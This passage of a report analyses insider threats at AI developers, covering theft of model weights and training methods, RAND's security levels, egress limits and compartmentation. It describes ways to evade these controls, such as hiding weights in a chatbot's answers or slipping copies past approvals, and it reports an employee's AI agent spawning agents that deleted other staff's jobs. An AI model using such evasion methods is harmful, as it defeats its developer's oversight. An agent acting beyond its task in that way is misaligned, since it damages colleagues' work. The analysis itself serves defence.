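When they announced the arrest, the director of national intelligence and the FBI director both went further than the charge, presenting the case as a matter of protecting American technology from theft. But in mid-November, according to The Times of Israel, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. A week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible, since prosecutors may be unable to prove that someone who has a secret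 meant to profit from it or pass it on.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan detained on 19 October as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was due on 3 December.

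Alfozan's trial is set for 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The judge has said he is worried that the defence is not receiving all the evidence it should. If convicted, Alfozan faces up to five years in prison.

### What room searches can catch

A search for hidden recorders produces far fewer false alarms than a review of computer logs. People often have innocent reasons for downloading many files, but hardly ever for hiding a recorder in a room where executives meet. A search also does not depend on computer records, so it can catch someone who has learned to avoid the monitoring software.

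Its main weakness is timing. Suppose that a team searches a room on one randomly chosen day in every 14 and never overlooks a device. (These figures are invented.) If someone leaves a recorder there for two of those days, the chance that the team finds it is 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. If he does the same in each of ten fortnights, the chance that the team finds it at least once is

1 − (12 ÷ 14)¹⁰ = 0.79, or 79%.

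Searches are therefore much more likely to catch repeated recording than a single recording, but many meetings may have been recorded by the time the device is found. The calculation also assumes that the insider cannot predict the searches. An employee who knows that the search team always comes on a Wednesday can remove his device on Tuesday evening.

Searching more rooms more often is expensive, so a company will usually concentrate on the few where people discuss its most valuable secrets. Ordinary meeting rooms get less attention, though engineers may explain a new training method there in more detail than executives would. A room search also won't find a phone recording in the pocket of someone at the meeting.

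OpenAI's staff training covers other ways that spoken and written secrets can leak. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the company tells employees to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. It also warns them about strangers who befriend them, such as a spy who brings a child to the playground and asks about their work. These precautions take little effort, but they would not have stopped a colleague from recording a meeting.

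The arrest has also prompted claims about how many other spies work at AI companies. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the newspaper that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number. One discovery shows that such leaks are possible, but we can infer very little about how common they are unless we know how many rooms companies searched without finding anything.

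### Files taken to a new employer

AI companies more often accuse departing staff of taking files. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, according to the same report. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar claim when it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who left for OpenAI. These accusations come from companies competing for the same people. The newspaper does not describe the files or how the companies noticed they were gone, so the two disputes are not yet good evidence about how to catch staff who take files.

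California law generally lets people leave for a competitor and use their skills there, so an employer can seldom object to the move itself. It needs evidence that the departing engineer took particular files or secrets, and it usually looks for that evidence in an exit review.

When an employee resigns, the security team lists what he has recently opened, copied, printed or sent, and compares it with his normal work. It closes his accounts, collects his laptop and phone, and keeps a copy of their contents in case of a dispute. A manager asks where he is going and whether he has company files at home, and the employee signs a statement that he has returned or deleted everything.

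The signed statement is the weakest part, since an honest employee would return the files anyway and a thief can lie, as Ding did. It can still help the employer in court, because someone who signed it cannot easily claim he forgot about the files or thought he could keep them.

The log review is more likely to succeed, because so many thieves copy files around the time they resign. As in Ding's case, it has to cover more than the last few weeks, since people often decide to leave long before they say so. Alfozan was allegedly discussing his departure with the Saudi royal at least five months before his arrest.

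An exit review also covers only the employer's systems and equipment. The company can freely examine a work laptop, but it needs the owner's consent or a court's help to examine a personal one. The recordings in Alfozan's case were on his personal computer, where OpenAI's logs would not have shown them. Investigators found them only after the room search gave them a reason to look there.

The new employer can also check for a competitor's files. If a recruit uploads them to its systems, the company may face a lawsuit, or a fine like Tokyo Electron Taiwan's, even if no manager asked for them. It can tell recruits in writing to bring nothing with them, and block uploads from their personal accounts in the first weeks. These measures are less useful against someone who brings the knowledge in his head, or whose new employer wants the files.

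## Preventing staff from copying model weights

By the time an exit review reveals that a departing engineer copied model weights, someone else may already be running the model, so AI developers have good reason to prevent the copying. Prevention is easier because the files are enormous and few employees need to handle them.

### Where companies keep weights and who needs them

During training, the computers periodically save the weights to storage servers so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Engineers later copy the finished weights to each data centre that will run the model, where machines load them into the memory of AI chips. Researchers may keep other copies for experiments. Some of these data centres belong to other companies. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists Claude models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with government versions on Amazon's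 secret and top-secret clouds.

Some staff have to move weight files between systems and repair the machines that load them. Most other staff only send the model questions and read its answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, partly because many more people need to know the architecture.

An incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and having its weights. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They had used models outside their assigned work, and the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, the route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most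 capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and the contractors had taken no weights. If they had, they would still have had the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

### RAND's list of attacks and its security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They then listed 38 methods that could help a thief obtain a model's weights.

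| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
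| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or getting a spy hired |

Insiders can use methods from many of these categories, and the experts generally agreed that they were a significant risk. Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. If a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, an insider can take it however well the company protects the original.

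RAND also divides attackers into five categories by the resources behind their operations. For each category it defines a security level (SL), with the minimum measures a company would probably need to stop such attackers. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limited to what people need, access logs, basic training |
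| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption during use, occasional integrity tests of staff |
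| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, routine inspection of devices |

SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is meant to stop them, but it might not stop an employee who has the help of a major intelligence agency. RAND categorizes attacks by the whole operation's resources, so that employee would belong with the state attackers at SL4 or SL5.

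The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

RAND made only small revisions to the report, in June 2024, but other researchers have extended its approach. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines insiders who tamper with a model instead of stealing it. An insider might alter the training data so that the finished model secretly favours someone's interests. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the insider doesn't need to take anything out. The paper recommends logs that nobody can alter, strict access controls and insider threat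 programmes. It describes theft as partly addressed and tampering as neglected.

### Fewer people and narrower access

The simplest control is to let fewer people reach the weights. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is willing to steal them. If 300 people have access, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26, or 26%.

With 20 people, it is about 2%. This assumes that the company picks the 20 without regard to loyalty and that outsiders do not single them out. In practice, a recruiter would concentrate on those 20, so they need closer vetting and more protection than other staff.

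RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to restrict access to model weights. Some said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth it. Researchers who have to ask a colleague to run each experiment will work more slowly, and a company competing with others may not accept that.

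A narrow interface reduces this conflict by letting researchers use the model without opening the weights file. A researcher asks a program to run the model on certain questions or train it further on certain data, and the program returns only the result. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that had no direct access to weights, according to the log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

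Such a program protects the weights only if nobody can secretly change it to release them. RAND therefore recommends keeping the code that touches the weights short and simple, with as little outside software as possible, and Anthropic planned to require review of changes to the code its systems run on. Former OpenAI employees and other sources told Reuters that researchers at the company often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. If a tool like that could read the weights, anyone who could edit it might be able to copy them.

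### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, a second employee must approve each request for access to model weights, as in the two-person rule used in nuclear work. Under the company's 2024 plans, the requester also had to give a reason and confirm the request with a physical security key, and access was to be temporary and as narrow as possible. Without a time limit, someone could request access honestly and steal the weights a year later.

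The approver sees the request but may not see what happens next. For example, an engineer might get a colleague's approval for a legitimate transfer of weights to a new data centre, then make a second copy along the way. A company can reduce this risk by approving only a specific operation, such as a transfer from one named server to another, and having software block everything else. Anthropic's systems also prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

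The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also recommends separation of duties. Under this principle, no individual or team can carry out every step of a sensitive task. For example, an engineer who can read the weights should not be able to raise the limit on outgoing data or delete the logs.

Several of Anthropic's other published controls mainly stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. The company requires physical security keys, makes privileged users log in again every hour and rejects requests from unapproved network locations. An authorised engineer at his own desk can meet all three requirements.

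### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It is especially useful for weights because a thief needs nearly the whole file, whereas a few pages of a secret design can be valuable on their own.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The weights fill 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a full copy takes

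8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

Copying 1 terabyte of model weights takes 1,000 days under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day. Compressing the weights shortens this time in proportion. For instance, a thief can store each parameter less precisely and accept a somewhat worse model.

| What the thief sends | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
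| The same model at half the size | 11 hours | 500 days |
| The same model at a quarter of the size | 5.6 hours | 250 days |
| A small model of 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 20 days |

The delay also gives monitoring software more chances to detect the transfer. If the software has a 1% chance of detecting it on any given day, it will probably miss a copy that takes 22 hours. If the days are independent, the chance of detecting a transfer at least once is 92% over 250 days and above 99.99% over 1,000 days. The real benefit is smaller, because software that classifies a steady trickle of data as normal one day will probably do the same the next.

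RAND's experts debated these limits heatedly. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to combine with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because computers do different jobs. A storage server that rarely sends anything out can work under a tight limit, but a public chatbot can't. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and four tokens make about three words. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 gigabyte holds about 190 million words, or 375,000 answers of 500 words. A chatbot with millions of daily users would need to send many times that each day.

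The company has to make an exception to the limit on outgoing data whenever engineers send a new model to another data centre, and an insider who can arrange such an exception can avoid the limit. An administrator may be able to change a limit set in software, which is why RAND's SL4 requires one built into hardware.

A network limit also doesn't stop staff from copying weights onto a storage device, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. At SL4, companies ban devices near the machines that hold the weights, and at SL5 they supervise everyone who enters and routinely inspect equipment.

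Anthropic puts egress controls first on its list of ten notable measures, but does not publish the rate of outbound data it allows. It claims only that the controls make theft slower and easier to detect.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A chatbot has to send out answers, so someone who controls the server might use them to smuggle out the weights. They could alter each answer slightly to encode a few bits of the file, then collect the answers through customer accounts. The text could still read normally, because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. Traffic monitoring would show the usual amount of data going to paying customers.

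A company can look for stolen data hidden in its model's answers by checking whether the model produced them. It records each question, the answer and the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. A separate, trusted machine then repeats the calculation for some of the answers. If the words differ, someone may have tampered with the server. The check has to allow for small differences because chips vary slightly in how they round numbers, and this leaves a thief a little room to hide data.

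The aim is to leave him so little room that the theft takes too long. Suppose his accounts receive 10 billion tokens a day and each token carries one hidden bit. He collects 1.25 gigabytes a day and has the full terabyte in 800 days. If the check forces him to hide only a hundredth as much, he needs 80,000 days, or about 219 years. (The figures are invented and generous to the thief, since a customer who bought 10 billion tokens a day would attract attention.)

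Anthropic has built a prototype check of this kind, which it calls inference verification. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that the prototype runs on the systems that answer customers and tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic to reveal any changes made in transit. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault, which suggests they can detect unexpected changes. The roadmap does not report how often the prototype raises false alarms or how much hidden data could get past it.

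### Encryption during use and special hardware

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies encrypt weights in storage and while sending them between data centres. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator with enough control over the machine may then be able to copy them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while a machine is using them. The AI developer keeps the decryption key on a separate system, which releases it only after the machine's chip proves that it is genuine and is running an approved program. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. This is particularly useful when the machine belongs to a cloud provider, whose staff the developer has not vetted.

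The protection depends on the approved program, because the chip will run any function that program has for exporting the weights. The people who approve programs and control the keys can therefore still do great damage, so a company should require a second person's consent for their actions too. A very capable attacker might also learn something from a chip's timing or electrical emissions, for which RAND recommends countermeasures only at its highest security levels.

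RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. The technology was not ready for large commercial systems in mid-2024, though the experts thought it could be soon. Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable measures does not include it, but the list is not meant to be complete.

RAND also recommends developing a new device for weights, modelled on the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys. These modules use a key without revealing it. The equivalent for AI would hold the weights and return only the model's answers, so that even its administrator could not export them. The developer would still have to trust the device's manufacturer. At SL5, RAND would allow only hardware that the developer has made itself or bought from an extremely reliable source.

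The strictest option is a network with no connection to the outside world. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main work systems under extreme security and was testing how much they slowed people down, but it had done little on the physical security that an isolated network would need. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which is easier than isolating the research that produces them.

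### Test attacks

A company can find out how well these measures work together by paying people to attack them. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code and instructions to test for insider threats. SL4 adds repeated attempts to get the weights out, some of them automated. Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks by outside specialists and fake model weights as decoys.

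In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems would test its defences alongside its own staff, and raised its maximum reward for reporting security flaws to $172,000. Such rewards mostly attract outsiders who start without an employee's access, so they are a poor test of the controls on staff. A better test would be to give the tester an ordinary engineer's account and see whether they could copy the model weights.

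Even a good result leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts to steal the weights and all of them fail. If each attempt really had a 14% chance of success, the chance of 20 failures would be

0.86²⁰ = 0.05, or 5%.

The company therefore cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 14%. The testers may also have overlooked a method that a real employee would know. A test will not reveal much if staff expect it, as the guards at Y-12 did when managers told them about mock attacks.

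### What the developers promise, and which insiders they exclude

Anthropic calls its current protection for powerful models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. Both are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but SL3 also covers threats from employees, while ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its scope.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access regardless of skill, so it excludes a skilled spy in the sales department who has no access and cannot request it. Read literally, it could also include cloud providers' staff who have access to the machines that run Claude. Anthropic's approval rules and egress limits make theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but the company does not claim that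 these measures are enough.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, which suggests people working for a foreign government. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. It called the revision minor, but the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal weights. The company began applying ASL-3 to its models the same month.

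Anthropic's report of August 2026 lists the same ten controls and still leaves out sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. The company says no leading developer can currently stop these attackers. It also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as developers make it harder to misuse a model through its normal interface or to train an imitation on its answers.

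Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once AI can replace large teams of top researchers. At that point, even malicious staff with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should not be able to use their company's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not, because it argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It does commit to delaying its own work if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Without a clear lead, it could continue developing such models with weaker security than it recommends.

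OpenAI describes its protection in more general terms. A spokesperson told Reuters, according to NDTV, that the company invests heavily in defending against insiders, cybercriminals and states. OpenAI also says that its main shared code repository contains no weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI does not exclude any group of insiders in these statements, but it also does not specify what kind of insider it expects to stop. This makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its statements than to hold Anthropic to its narrower promise.

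Anthropic (2026) said in announcing the third version of its policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted somewhat similar standards. Anthropic has an interest in showing that others followed its example, and similar frameworks can still treat insiders differently. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is a better guide to what the large developers agree on. It recommends minimal access, approval by two or more administrators, monitoring of staff behaviour, and training that encourages colleagues to hold one another to account. These recommendations may not suit every firm, and the brief does not limit how many people may have access to the weights or how fast data may leave.

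Anthropic admits to a gap in its monitoring. An employee whose use of AI tools the company did not log gave an AI agent a task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which the company noticed when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. A thief who used an agent in the same way would avoid deleting anything. According to rud.is, monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of such clusters. Anthropic aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

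That deadline is close to the date when Anthropic thinks it may need much stronger security. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target date for hardening its internal systems against theft is 1 July 2027. By that date, it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the planned improvements.

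## Limiting what staff can learn about training methods

A limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data would make stealing a terabyte of model weights take 1,000 days, but it would do almost nothing to protect a training method. A 500-word description of a method takes up about 3 kilobytes, so more than 300,000 copies would fit within the daily limit. Even 50,000 lines of code, at roughly 40 bytes a line, would use only 0.2% of it. An insider can also explain the method in person, without sending any data.

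A developer can instead limit how many people know each method. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this compartmentation as the central protection for training secrets, which they call "algorithmic insights."

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Training methods are harder to restrict than model weights, which a company can keep on a few servers and ban from laptops, because researchers write the code on their own machines, discuss the results in chat channels and remember what they did. People outside the research team, such as the engineers who keep a training run going, may also need to know the method.

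Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a training secret, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six additions mostly involve people seeing, hearing or remembering something, such as a former employee passing on a method or a stranger on a train reading it on a laptop screen. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these leaks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

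A company first has to decide which methods are worth protecting. How easily a method leaks depends on its size, how many people need it, the forms in which it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Its value to a thief depends on how readily it works in other models and how long it will stay ahead of what rivals know.

A technique that takes two sentences to explain is easy to leak, and it is worth stealing if it works in any language model and users can't detect it in the product. By contrast, users of a reasoning model can see that it works through a problem before answering, so a company gains little by hiding that general idea after release. It may still want to hide how it trained the model.

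RAND leaves the choice of methods to each company. It also doesn't match controls to kinds of method, because the same method usually exists in several forms. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

### RAND's five levels for training secrets

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same five categories of attacker as the levels for model weights. RAND illustrates them with an imaginary company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

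| Level | Measures that bear on insiders | What Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | None | The full method, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| ISL1 | Logged and encrypted communication, security software on important computers | The full method, from a repository open to every employee |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with those who need to know, security training, exit procedures | A summary from the other team's leader, after her manager asks for it |
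| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, sensitivity labels, monitoring of staff behaviour | A summary without the technical details, sent through a logged channel that raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, searches at exits, limits on travel, reporting of relationships | An individually marked summary, after two people approve it |
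| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, no remote work, one compartment per person, possibly housing on site | A summary on a storage device, handed over by people whose colleagues she cannot identify |

At level 2 and above, Chen gets an answer to her question without learning the method. This works only if the person writing the summary understands what she needs. If the method interacts with her data in a way that neither team expects, she may never see the detail that would have revealed the interaction.

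Compartments reduce how much one leaker can take, but they don't make a leak less likely. Suppose again that one employee in 1,000 is willing to leak, this time at a company with 1,000 researchers and ten valuable methods. The chance that it employs at least one such person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If everyone knows every method, that person can leak all ten. If each team of 100 knows only its own method, the chance that a given method is exposed falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. But some people have to combine the work of several teams. If 50 researchers can see all ten methods, the chance that at least one of them is willing to leak everything is still 5%.

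Compartments are also RAND's main defence against a spy whom a foreign state has trained and placed in the company. At level 4 the spy should be able to reach only one area of research, but the company may still struggle to detect him. Level 5 adds government-style vetting, which RAND calls a more direct but imperfect defence.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher ones justified the harm to research. Some with a background in computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for protection against states. Of the 20 participants, RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets leak than how much these measures would slow researchers.

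### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI's practices, as described to Reuters by five people familiar with them, were in some respects closer to level 1. The company stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-storage service, and in the messaging system Slack, according to the Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried in November 2026.

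Some OpenAI employees had been complaining about security to the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Several concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that the shared repository lacks critical details of its models and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The complaints and OpenAI's reply could both be accurate if the company tightened its rules after many of the complaints, but it is unclear from either when it did so or how many valuable methods remain in the shared code.

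The repository's dense, complicated code may once have deterred thieves. AI agents have weakened that protection because they can search large amounts of code and explain what they find, so an insider no longer needs to know where a method is or understand the surrounding code.

If a company's own AI coding assistant can read every repository, it may reveal a method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the original file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. Giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it could address the problem. It would not have helped with OpenAI's shared repository, where the employees themselves had broad access, and it might not have stopped Alfozan from allegedly using an internal AI tool to search for officials' meetings.

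Someone who takes over an ordinary employee's account can read whatever that employee can. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

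### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from an online forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI later told Reuters that he had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means staff had discussed design details where every colleague could read them.

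In April 2023, executives told the staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and he had taken no customer information.

Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members. In an interview quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or important training secrets.

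OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. According to NDTV, he said the company had told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of the breach, which it said it had dealt with before he joined. The company accused him of leaking a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denied that it contained sensitive information.

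The memo's title was a provocation, and public accounts contain no evidence that China had infiltrated OpenAI. But the memo's argument did not depend on the 2023 hacker working for China, because a foreign agent with an ordinary employee's access could have read the same discussions.

### Conversations, screens and strangers

Access rules cannot stop employees from talking about what they legitimately know, so companies also train their staff. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The company also warns them that outsiders may offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

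In one of OpenAI's training stories, foreign spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. Elicitation, in which intelligence officers draw out information through seemingly innocent conversation, is subtler and may be harder to resist. For example, a stranger at a conference might describe a training problem and let a researcher offer the solution.

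AI researchers are especially prone to revealing secrets in conversation because their field grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. They may also not know which details their employer considers secret. Staff training is therefore likely to work better if the company has labelled its sensitive methods, which RAND expects only at security level 3 and above. Researchers who know that a particular method is secret can avoid that subject and still have a normal conversation, whereas a general warning to be careful leaves them to guess which subjects to avoid.

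### Secrecy and the speed of research

OpenAI has also tried much stricter compartmentation. By 2025 it had introduced "information tenting", which allowed only staff formally admitted to a project to see or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. While the company was developing its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, staff had to check that colleagues were cleared before talking about it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." The policy slowed collaboration, and OpenAI later refined it.

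Supporters of open debate argue that researchers make breakthroughs by combining ideas from different teams, and that many prefer to work where they can discuss their results. If a company hides one team's failed experiments, another team may waste months repeating them. Strict secrecy would also limit whom a company can employ on its best projects. At level 5, RAND would restrict the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States. Leading AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and American law generally forbids them to reject people because of their nationality.

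Safety researchers have a separate reason to want more openness: outsiders can hardly judge the dangers of a new model design without knowing something about it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over an alleged leak about its model designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Before they were fired, they had warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable but hide more of their reasoning.

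Companies are reluctant to share this information. Anthropic agreed to give the safety organisation METR access similar to an employee's, but told its staff not to share model architectures because of the high risk of a leak. A company could admit two or three named reviewers to the relevant compartment, which would add far less risk than opening the design to thousands of employees. The reviewers would also need permission to publish their conclusions.

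The case for secrecy is that one leak can give away an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition prevents companies from acting on this argument. He wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

A rough calculation shows how much speed might be worth giving up. At the average pace of 2012 to 2023, a single method that halves the computing power needed for a given performance is worth about eight months of progress. Suppose that compartmentation slows research by 10%, which costs the company 1.2 months of progress a year. It pays for itself if it prevents the leak of one such method every

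8 ÷ 1.2 = 6.7 years.

If it slows research by 30%, it has to prevent one every 2.2 years. (The slowdowns are invented, and the calculation treats a month lost by the company as being as bad as a month gained by a rival.)

The calculation overstates the value of secrecy if the rival would soon have found the method anyway. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Secrecy can then delay a rival but probably can't keep it from gaining the capability eventually. Sharing on a need-to-know basis has few drawbacks and seems worthwhile for most unpublished methods. Strict compartments are easier to justify for the few methods that competitors are unlikely to find within a year or so, or that would help someone build a dangerous capability.

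### What researchers can take to their next job

Departing researchers take what they know with them, even if compartments limited what they could learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret. Some of the most useful knowledge is about what doesn't work. A researcher who steers new colleagues away from a failed approach may save them months of work without describing any of his old employer's methods.

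American law distinguishes between trade secrets and a person's general skill and experience. An engineer may use the general skill he has gained in training large models reliably, but not an unpublished recipe that his former employer took reasonable steps to protect. In most states this applies whether he copied the recipe or memorised it. Taking a recipe from memory is much harder for the employer to prove, because there is no download to show a court.

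California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Its courts have also rejected the argument that a person can be barred from a job because he would inevitably use his old employer's secrets there. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets judges forbid the misuse of a secret, but it does not let them prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions they place on the job must be based on evidence that he threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what he knows.

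The law also allows competitors to discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. So a researcher's move between two companies is weak evidence of theft, even if both start using the same method within months of each other. A company has a better case if it can show who had access to the method and that it told them it was secret. The labels and confidentiality agreements that RAND recommends at level 3 would help prove this, even if they did not prevent the leak.

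In some other places, such as England, an employer can keep a departing researcher on full pay for several months without assigning any work. This helps protect methods that will soon lose their value, but does little for those that will stay useful for years.

### How far the nuclear experience applies

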